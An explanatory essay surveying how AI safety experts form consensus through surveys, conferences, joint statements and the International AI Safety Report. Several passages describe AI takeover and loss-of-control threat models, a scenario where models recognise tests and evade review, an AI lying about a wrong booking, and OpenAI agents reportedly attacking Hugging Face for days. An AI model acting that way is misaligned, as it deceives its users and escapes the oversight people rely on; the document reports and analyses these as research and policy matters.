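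The scale's wording did not work at all for one category, the welfare of AI systems, because it covered harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, but not to AI. Saeri and colleagues left this category out of their charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. The claim that all 24 risks exceed 5% still includes it.

A few high answers can also push an average above 10%. Suppose 80% of the experts give a risk a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and 20% give it 60%. The average is 14.4%, which would put the risk among the 18 above 10%, even though the median is 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians for its tournament and used a different definition of catastrophe, both reasons not to compare the two sets of results directly.

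In a small group, one person's answer can noticeably shift the average. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, and their answers averaged 12% with mitigations. If one of them had answered 10% instead of 80%, the average would have fallen by about two points, to roughly the 10% line.

### How 14 people ranked 68 security projects

The Delphi study asked what could go wrong. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked what to do about one part of the problem, protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. The paper came out in July 2026 and is mainly the work of Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and RAND, a policy research organisation. The ranking took several steps:

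1. The researchers invited 30 senior experts to interviews. Five accepted, and their ideas led to a preliminary list of 60 projects.
2. At a workshop under the Chatham House Rule, 14 people brainstormed further projects. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
3. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 68 projects.
4. The participants separately rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups.
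5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
6. The researchers searched public sources for existing efforts on each project.

They then calculated cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, so if three teams are already working on something, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had seen.

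The paper gives scores for 20 of the 68 projects, including these:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing government intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run (confidential computing) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
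| Methods for auditing the security of AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Standards for expert teams that attack AI systems to test them | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public collection of guides and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The collection of guides has the lowest importance of the 20 but the highest cost-effectiveness, because dividing by effort and existing work affects the result far more than importance does. The divisor is about 4 for the guides and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing.

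The ranking also depends heavily on how the ratings were converted. The published averages and measures of spread are precise enough to work out some of the original ratings. Just nine people must have rated the deterrence strategy, four of them with a 5, two with a 4, two with a 3 and one with a 2. Eleven people rated confidential computing, four with a 5 and seven with a 4. On the original scale, confidential computing has the higher average, 4.36 against 4.00, and nobody thought it unimportant. The deterrence strategy comes first only because the conversion counts a 5 ten times as much as a 4, and a larger share of its raters gave it a 5 (four of nine, compared with four of eleven).

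The collection of guides' first place for cost-effectiveness is even less secure. By the same reasoning, twelve people rated it, and only one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its average importance would have dropped from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, putting it outside the top ten.

The conversion makes sense if a few projects really are ten times as important as the rest, because an ordinary average would hide them. But with so few raters, anyone who uses the top rating freely has a lot of influence on the results. Gekker and colleagues warn that the method may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgements.

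Irregular also sells the kind of testing and auditing that several of the recommendations would encourage, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this in detail, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The workshop participants supplied the importance ratings, so the conflict doesn't invalidate the ranking. But another team should repeat the exercise before a funder relies on the ranking of auditing methods and testing standards as second and third in cost-effectiveness.

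The final agenda has 18 priority areas, drawn from the top of both rankings. Three projects on sharing information overlapped so much that they became one area. Otherwise, a single idea would have held several places on the list just because participants had described it differently.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had asked about cost more directly. They asked 53 experts to rate 105 research areas in AI reliability and security on how likely each was to reduce harm and how much progress $10 million would buy. These ratings are closer to what a funder needs to know. However, the experts mostly rated only areas in which they had expertise, so far fewer than 53 people rated each area.

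### The 2023 survey of company practices

It is easier to get high levels of agreement by asking about each measure separately. In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to say how far they agreed with 50 statements about what developers of AGI should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, received 51 responses. For each of five practices, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that companies should adopt it:

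- assessing the risks of a model before releasing it;
- testing it for dangerous capabilities;
- having outsiders audit it;
- restricting unsafe uses of it;
- red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

A respondent could agree with all 50 statements without giving anything up. The survey therefore shows that few of these experts objected to outside audits, but not whether they would accept a delayed release or a smaller research budget to get them.

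Reviewers made similar points in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*. They rated the survey highly, but said that its sample may be biased and that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from putting it into effect. One reviewer suspected that some statements came from what the companies were already doing, which would make their agreement unsurprising.

Some of these practices have since become law in the European Union, whose rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. The rules require developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess those risks and evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

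Elsewhere, much still depends on the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that link stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. But *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compared OpenAI's document with the 24 risks used in the Delphi study and concluded that it does not commit the company to any particular safeguard. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its main safety pledge. Near-unanimous support in 2023 did not prevent either outcome, and Saeri and colleagues cite the OpenAI analysis and Anthropic's decision as evidence that self-regulation may fail.

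### A review of threat models

Respondents to a poll may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey's questions about human extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A poll can measure how worried researchers are without specifying how extinction would happen, but its result gives little guidance on what to prevent.

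*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an earlier poll, did ask about mechanisms, meaning what respondents thought would have gone wrong if an existential catastrophe occurred. It deliberately did not ask what anyone should do about it. Readers still argued about how its scenarios were defined.

In a newer project, Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute want to sort out the definitions before asking for agreement. *Solving the Right Problem* is their systematic review of published threat models for existential risk from AI. The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, and asked experts to suggest anything missing. The review includes documents that develop a threat model or a way of classifying threat models, but not those that only cite someone else's. The team published these rules in advance,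 which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient documents later.

Threat models differ in ways that matter for policy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment, governance* gives several examples, including a takeover by a self-improving AI, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because the economy and the state no longer need their work or consent. A reliable way to shut down a rogue system would help in the first case but do little in the second, where no system has to go rogue and many people may want to keep using the AI.

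Existential Risk Observatory believes that researchers often misunderstand each other because they don't say which threat model they have in mind. This is a personal impression, and the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project suggests that misunderstanding explains only part of the disagreement.

In spring 2026 the team was still reviewing the literature and had not fully examined every document on its list. Once the review is finished, the team plans to seek consensus on the cruxes behind the threat models, and then to study which technical and political measures suit each one.

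## Two conferences of 2026: the Summit on Existential Security and The Curve

Two conferences in 2026 brought people together in person, whereas the experts in MIT's Delphi study answered alone and online. The conferences differed mainly in whom they invited. The Summit on Existential Security gathered people who already work on reducing existential risk. In February its organisers polled them on how great the risk is and which work needs more money and staff. The Curve, held in Berkeley, California, in October, brought safety researchers together with investors, union leaders, politicians and others who often disagree with them. Earlier conversations at The Curve also contributed to the 2025 joint statement from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

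### Who came to the Summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the main effective altruism conferences, holds the Summit by invitation only. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* explains how the organisers chose about 160 guests that year. A committee of eight advisers invited some people for their work and for the help they might give other guests. The organisers also asked some 25 people to recommend contacts whom the rest of the community might not know. At CEA's earlier events, people with few connections had often gained the most.

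This way of choosing guests suits a meeting where people make plans and find collaborators, but it produces a poor survey sample because every guest gets onto the list through someone CEA already trusts. CEA also wrote in 2023 that it was not trying to gather the people who did the most valuable work. When the organisers published the 2026 survey, however, they described the guests as "leaders and key thinkers" in the existential risk and AI safety communities.

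Before the 2026 meeting, guests wrote memos for one another. The organisers recommended some at the start, and guests could vote for the ones they liked. Some memos proposed plans for a crisis or exercises about the world after AGI. Others argued that companies were shaping the character of their models without much thought. Several warned that the people who control an aligned AI, meaning one that does what they want, might use it to entrench their own power.

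### What 59 guests answered

The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to it:

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

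The average estimate of the risk was 34%, well above the median of 25%, partly because nine people put it at 70% or more. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also started with a median of 25%, although its definition of catastrophe was narrower.

Some of the spread arises because respondents define "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not apply the word to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human had disappeared. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different numbers.

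The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as automatable once someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers bought them. The definition includes builders, barbers and waiters, so it requires capable robots as well as software. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

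People who expected AGI sooner tended to be slightly more worried. The correlation between the year and the risk was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for roughly 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must have come from something else, such as how hard people think alignment is. In the memos, some people described alignment as solvable and thought developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour of recent models, while others held that current models were misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable ones.

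### More work on human takeover

The organisers also asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents agreed most strongly on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it, and the average score was +0.78. Work on improving the long-run future beyond avoiding disaster came next, with +0.51.

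The field's standard story and a human takeover both begin with people building AI that surpasses them. In the standard story, the AI has the wrong goals and takes power for itself, whereas in a human takeover it obeys a few people and takes power for them. Research that makes AI obedient would help prevent an AI takeover but could make a human takeover easier. Supporters of more work on human takeover consider it about as important as misaligned AI and much more neglected.

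Misaligned AI takeover scored an average of −0.14, which the organisers thought might be their most surprising result. It is also fragile. If all 59 people answered, their scores add up to about −8, so the average would have been about zero if eight people had answered one step higher.

Respondents' views also varied with their timelines. Those who expected an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. One possible reason is that people with longer timelines trust existing researchers to make progress in the time that remains, while people with shorter ones see an unsolved problem and little time to solve it. The overall average depends on how many people from each group attended, so ten more guests who expected AGI soon might have changed it to a slight lean in the other direction.

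The question was also ambiguous, as a critic pointed out in the comments on the published results. Some respondents may have wanted every kind of work to grow. Others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, which would require voting "less" for something. A person who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger could still vote "less" if work on it already receives most of the money. One respondent said that the answers reflected which problems were most neglected.

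Guests could then pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought needed significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. If everyone had picked three at random, each sub-field would have received about 21%. The options limited the answers here, too. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause in AI development as its own category, and would have given it "much more".

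### The dispute over the survey

The same critic had a larger complaint about how the agreement came about. According to the critic, CEA invites people partly because they share a cluster of ideas, has them read memos in which some of the most central people in that cluster argue for a priority, polls them, and then presents the result as what the leaders of the field believe. The critic identified the cluster with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that it represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic considered the survey "in some sense useful" but thought it mostly amplified existing voices.

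The critic made this charge only about human takeover. The critic said that several widely read memos by high-status people had promoted it as a priority, and that the organisers had put those memos on the reading list.

One of the organisers accepted part of this. The guests did share many views, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk. Some talks and some of the most popular memos did emphasise human takeover, and some people took the survey after reading those memos. But the organisers had recommended memos only at the beginning and soon switched to ordering them by guests' votes. Memos on the dangers of aligned AI received many votes, more than some that the organisers had recommended. The organiser had planned the survey partly because people already disagreed about resources, so many guests would have thought about the question before. The organiser did not have the full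 data but thought it likely that many had answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

The voting is a weaker defence than it looks. A memo that the organisers recommend on the first day gets more early readers, which may start an information cascade in which later readers vote for it because others did. The voters were also the people whose selection the critic had objected to. The point about timing is stronger, and the organisers could check it if they recorded when each answer arrived. If people who answered early gave human takeover as much weight as people who answered late, the memos probably made little difference.

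A survey taken before the memos went out would have shown what guests believed when they accepted the invitation. If 41 of the 59 had already wanted more work on human takeover, the memos could explain hardly any of the final 43. If only 25 had wanted it, the memos would be the obvious explanation for most of the rise. Even then, a second poll could not show whether a good argument had persuaded people or they had followed respected colleagues. To learn something about that, the organisers could have shown half of the guests the memos without the writers' names.

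An early survey would have done nothing about the guest list. Another commenter named five groups that care about existential risk but don't fit the description of the Summit's circle:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and people close to it;
- PauseAI and its allies, who according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* try to turn public concern into political action, particularly for an international treaty;
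- academic machine learning researchers;
- people who study how many AI systems, and the societies around them, interact;
- people around Anthropic, who are more positive about racing to build advanced AI.

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented, but did not find this very reassuring. The attendee thought a better test was whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from the first group, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score on it. The attendee belonged to the fourth group and placed the original critic there too, so neither was a neutral judge of who was missing. There was also the opposite complaint, that a gathering this large includes too many people who are not leading thinkers for its average view to be that of "leaders".

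Other readers pointed out that who attends affects the estimated dates as well as the estimated risk. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and those who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The effect could be large. One reader compared the Summit with AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in autumn 2023. In the survey, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120, compared with 2031 to 2036 at the Summit. The survey used a different definition and took place more than two years earlier, but neither difference seems big enough to explain the gap.

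The 59 answers show that most respondents in this well-connected circle wanted more work on human takeover, and that they disagreed widely on how likely a catastrophe is. This is useful to know because the group includes people with influence over grants. The concern extends beyond the circle, since the Delphi study's broader panel had ranked concentration of power second among its concerns months earlier. It is unclear whether the wider safety community would move resources away from misaligned AI, because the Summit's guests were almost evenly split on it.

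### A conference for opposing camps

The Curve started in 2024 with 220 people, according to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), and grew to about 350 in its second year. The institute, which hosts the conference, is a think tank that brings together experts from different disciplines and publishes on AI. The 2026 edition aims to share knowledge, bring disagreements into the open and make progress towards solutions, according to the institute's *The Curve*. The organisers choose guests from applicants and people whom others recommend, and try to mix "accelerationists and safety advocates", technology executives and labour leaders.

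The speakers announced for 2026 include Yoshua Bengio and two of Anthropic's co-founders, but also the president of the service workers' union SEIU and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen was helping to launch a $100 million fund against AI regulation in 2025. Another speaker, the writer Joe Allen, opposes merging people with machines and largely opposes AI, from a somewhat apocalyptic Christian point of view. His interview drew the biggest crowd at the 2025 conference.

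All guests are supposed to believe that AI will transform society, which rules out anyone who thinks it is mostly hype. So the guests differ widely on what to do about AI but much less on whether it matters. A wall poster at the 2025 meeting let people rate AI's importance on a scale up to 10, and most chose 10. On a similar scale, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts averaged about 8.

Organisers hope that people will talk more freely than they do in public, so they favour small groups and debates, keep the building open late and encourage guests to skip sessions for a good conversation. Some sessions in 2025 were off the record. For 2026 the institute announced a separate series of sessions under the Chatham House Rule, but the blogger Zvi reports in *The Curve Bends You* that the rule applied by default to the whole event because AI had become such serious business. The rule limits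 what people who weren't there can learn. A reader told that "one lab leader" became more afraid of losing control can't find out which company the person leads or how many of the others felt the same.

Even with these limits, the published accounts show how views changed between two meetings. Eli Pariser, who co-directs a nonprofit that designs online communities, attended both. His *What I Saw Around The Curve* reports that guests in 2025 broadly agreed that progress would accelerate. They generally expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that do AI research build better ones, to be still some time off, perhaps a few years or much longer.

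At one session, Sayash Kapoor and *AI 2027*'s lead author discussed what they agreed on. Both thought the length of programming tasks AI can complete alone might quadruple within a year. That is a doubling every six months, about half the pace METR's measurements imply. Pariser came away thinking that people often misread the normal-technology view as a forecast of slow technical progress. Its proponents expect substantial progress in the laboratory but a long delay before it changes everyday life.

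### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

The two sides argued in public before they looked for common ground. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* debated Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan separately, and his co-author Eli Lifland debated Kapoor. Nicholas Carlini based the first draft of their joint text on conversations with them at the July 2025 Georgetown workshop, at The Curve and elsewhere.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expect AI to radically transform the world within a decade, bringing machines far more intelligent than people and possibly factories that build things atom by atom. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over most mental tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. But they think people will still have plenty to do controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

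*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute by separating the period before "strong AGI" from what would follow its arrival. The paper defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people move to other tasks when AI takes over one, and the tasks that remain unautomated hold back the whole process. They also accept that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade, since it would be better than people at moving to the new tasks too.

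Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can create strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They think a system's abilities depend on its surroundings as well as its design, so it would have to improve through long contact with the real world, which limits the pace. If strong AGI appeared within ten years, they would conclude that their view had failed. *AI 2027* treats today's systems as forerunners of strong AGI.

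Short-run forecasts are easier to agree on. All five writers thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every benchmark (a standard test of ability) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their main models of 2025. But none of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but would not accidentally book a flight to London and then lie about it.

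These two forecasts are compatible because a system can do well on average and still fail badly now and then. The writers disagree about how much the failures matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks don't measure what an employer needs, so they would learn little from a perfect score on programming tests about whether AI can replace programmers. *AI 2027* also acknowledges the gap, but considers it smaller and treats some tests of AI research as important evidence. Perfect scores on those tests would therefore make a poor crux, because one side would take them as a warning and the other would hardly change its mind.

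The agreement on the next few years also came about partly because one side changed its forecasts. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland and Larsen each gave 2031. By November the three had pushed their dates back by two to four years because of events and improvements to their forecasting model. That let them agree, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

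All five agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can keep such systems in check. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects the controls to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people, so it treats solving alignment as far more urgent. All five think a secret surge in AI's abilities would be dangerous and want companies to quickly tell the public about new capabilities and safety incidents. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it and people learn about its weaknesses.

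The wider disagreement continued in longer replies. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority. In part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground is hard to find, and say that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other. The five writers still planned to work together on measurements that would show early which future was coming. A reader had asked for nearly the same thing, namely what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind.

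Some of the shared forecasts now look wrong. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods. Yet the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept going for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but by October 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

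A defender of the joint text could say that people still helped with the mathematics, but that reply depends on the word "independently". The defender could also say that 2026 is no longer really the period "before strong AGI", but that concedes much of the normal-technology view. Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement among friends because opponents are less likely to share blind spots. Here, however, both sides had underestimated the same thing. So had the guests at The Curve in 2025, whose median date for a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize was about 2032, though Zvi considered the question settled a year later.

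### October 2026

The third edition of The Curve took place from 2 to 4 October. In the month before, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a global slowdown under the slogan "pace the frontier". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the other three company leaders from the 2017 Asilomar conference, supported him, as The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports.

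*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a friendly meeting with fear bordering on panic underneath. Organisers of a panel on self-improvement opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year AI agents write most of the code, by the middle they run most of the experiments, and by the end they set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work. Tests stop being reliable because models recognise them, and human reviewers gradually stop saying no. Most people Pariser spoke with seemed to accept this timeline and thought the process would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.

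By Zvi's account, a majority in a poll at the conference expected AI to train a better successor on its own within two years, and many expected it within six months. Helen Toner, who runs the Georgetown centre where the 2025 workshop took place, was more cautious. She thought a "minimum viable superintelligence" was perhaps five to ten years away. It would work alone for long periods and keep learning, though it might never braid a child's hair well.

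The average rating of AI's importance fell by 0.23 points between the 2025 and 2026 posters. Zvi found this hard to reconcile with the dates people gave, and blamed guests who had not kept up. But different groups of people filled in the two posters. Zvi also noticed that the conference had begun to attract more senior people who followed the technology less closely, and a few dozen of them could lower the average without anyone changing their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking the same people again.

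Guests expected widely different futures, and many still chose a "normal technology" scenario. Zvi, who puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%, thought many of them were in denial. Guests agreed more that companies lacked a long-term plan for safety. After hearing a rival's alignment plan, an employee of a major developer told Pariser that it was basically the same as their own and that nobody had a reasonable plan beyond the next 14 months. Many hope that current AI will do the research needed to align its successors. The Summit's memos had discussed this hope in similar terms. Some called it a viable strategy, and others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

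### How to slow down

The joint text of 2025 had left out any halt to AI development. A year later, slowing down was a main topic at The Curve. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of top AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. At panel after panel, Bengio pressed speakers to support a ban on recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, called for a temporary ban. In the policy discussions Zvi heard, the main question was how to slow down if people decided they wanted to.

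One difficulty is deciding where to draw the line. AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes proposes them, and a company can move from one stage to the next without ever clearly deciding to. The Beijing red line had the same problem, because it required "human approval" without defining it.

A panellist suggested a rule that avoids the definition. A company could use a model for its own research only after the model had been public for some months. With a six-month wait, a company could complete at most two rounds a year of using one model to help build the next. But the rule would reward companies for releasing a model early, possibly before they understood its dangers.

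Two debaters disagreed about who should set the pace of AI development. Both feared that too much regulation would give a government sole control of a very powerful technology, and that too little would give one company or government similar power. One wanted Congress to act urgently, so that research would not advance faster than people's ability to make the most advanced AI safe for wide use. The other preferred to make companies legally liable for harm and have them insure each other, with regulation only for dangers that nobody can insure, such as engineered diseases. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would have to pay for their accidents.

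Pariser thought insurance could help but would work too slowly. Legal risk took more than 15 years to catch up with social media, but guests were talking about a process that might start within months. One of the debaters also admitted that nobody knows how to price a policy that covers the end of humanity.

The recurring worry was that another country, usually China, would develop more powerful AI first. The institute's speaker list includes two people from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI but nobody from a Chinese company that builds advanced models.

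## Presenting agreement to governments and the public

AI safety researchers present their agreement to outsiders mainly through long scientific assessments and short signed statements. The International AI Safety Report, the best-known assessment, is about 220 pages long and contains no policy recommendations. The employees' letter on slowing AI development that came up at The Curve is fewer than 200 words long and contains one request to the US government.

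### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned the report and provides its administrative staff, according to the report's Office of the Chair. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, which published its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

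More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain. A team of over 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. Three groups then review a full draft:

- a panel whose members 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated;
- senior researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu;
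- companies and civil society organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company can veto a sentence. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Many Americans still took part as individuals.

The contributors hold differing views about AI. All four conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took part, as did Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* was an informal reviewer. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, or even of Bengio. Their agreement that it is a reasonable summary of the evidence does not mean that they agree about the future of AI.

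### How the writers handle disagreement

The chapter on loss of control covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, because they think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and some of them consider human extinction a plausible result.

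"Some" could mean 5% of experts or 60%, so an official can't tell from this passage which view is more common. But the text does explain where the disagreement comes from. For control to be lost, AI would need the ability to undermine it, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing. Experts make different predictions about all three. This explanation helps a government more than a single average would, because the government can restrict what AI systems have access to without first settling what they will be able to do.

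The writers treat employment in a similar way. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect wages and employment to fall significantly. They disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Each topic also has a section on gaps in the evidence. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) highlighted the writers' conclusion that AI's overall course remains "deeply uncertain".

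### Why there are no recommendations

Bengio and colleagues want to inform policy without recommending specific measures. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The right balance depends on which mistake a country would rather risk, which scientists cannot decide for it. Leaving out recommendations probably also makes it easier for countries with very different laws to support the project.

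In practice this means setting out trade-offs. Keeping AI out of power grids, for instance, would reduce the danger if a system misbehaved but would also give up some benefits. Bengio is more forthcoming when he speaks for himself. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, and at The Curve that October he asked people to support a ban on recursive self-improvement. Readers who know him as a campaigner may doubt that he is a neutral chair, which is one reason the review by others matters.

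A report without recommendations still influences policy through the topics it covers. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to avoid duplicating other assessments, but the choice brings the report closer to the concerns of the AI safety community and further from those of AI ethics.

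The writers also struggle to keep up with advances in AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had begun to publish shorter updates between editions. The first came out in October 2025, and a second, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. The 2026 edition, published in February, uses evidence from before December 2025. It concluded that AI agents could not yet work on their own long enough for a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for days. People stopped the attack, so it was not a loss of control in the report's sense, but an official who relied on the 2026 edition would have been poorly prepared for it.

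### A proposal for NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences for AI researchers, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who also helped to write the International AI Safety Report, proposed a new task for the conference in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (October 2025). Researchers produce evidence in their papers and Bengio's team summarises it, but Bommasani found no established process for forming a consensus about it.

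Bommasani thinks such a process must be open to a wide range of scientists and free of outside pressure. He rules out the international AI summits because politics dominates them. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for the UN since 1988. Its scientists argue until they agree, without voting, and where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. Governments go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Bommasani admits that critics think the IPCC plays down extreme outcomes because it seeks consensus.

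He suggests three inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a special category for papers, and conference debates with surveys before and after. The surveys would be an improvement, because neither the Singapore meetings nor the Summit on Existential Security measured whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

He would start with narrow questions that existing policies depend on. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but researchers have not agreed on which evaluations those are. They also disagree about thresholds, such as the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Training computation can be measured fairly reliably but may be a poor guide to danger. How many people use a model, and for what, may be a better guide but is harder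 to measure. Researchers could agree on the strengths and weaknesses of each measure even if they disagreed about whether to regulate at all.

Bommasani expects two objections. Many computer scientists think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others think the field is too divided. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. People can also agree on how to study a question before they agree on the answer. For example, the first International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that governments should judge open AI models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people could already do without them. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk was.

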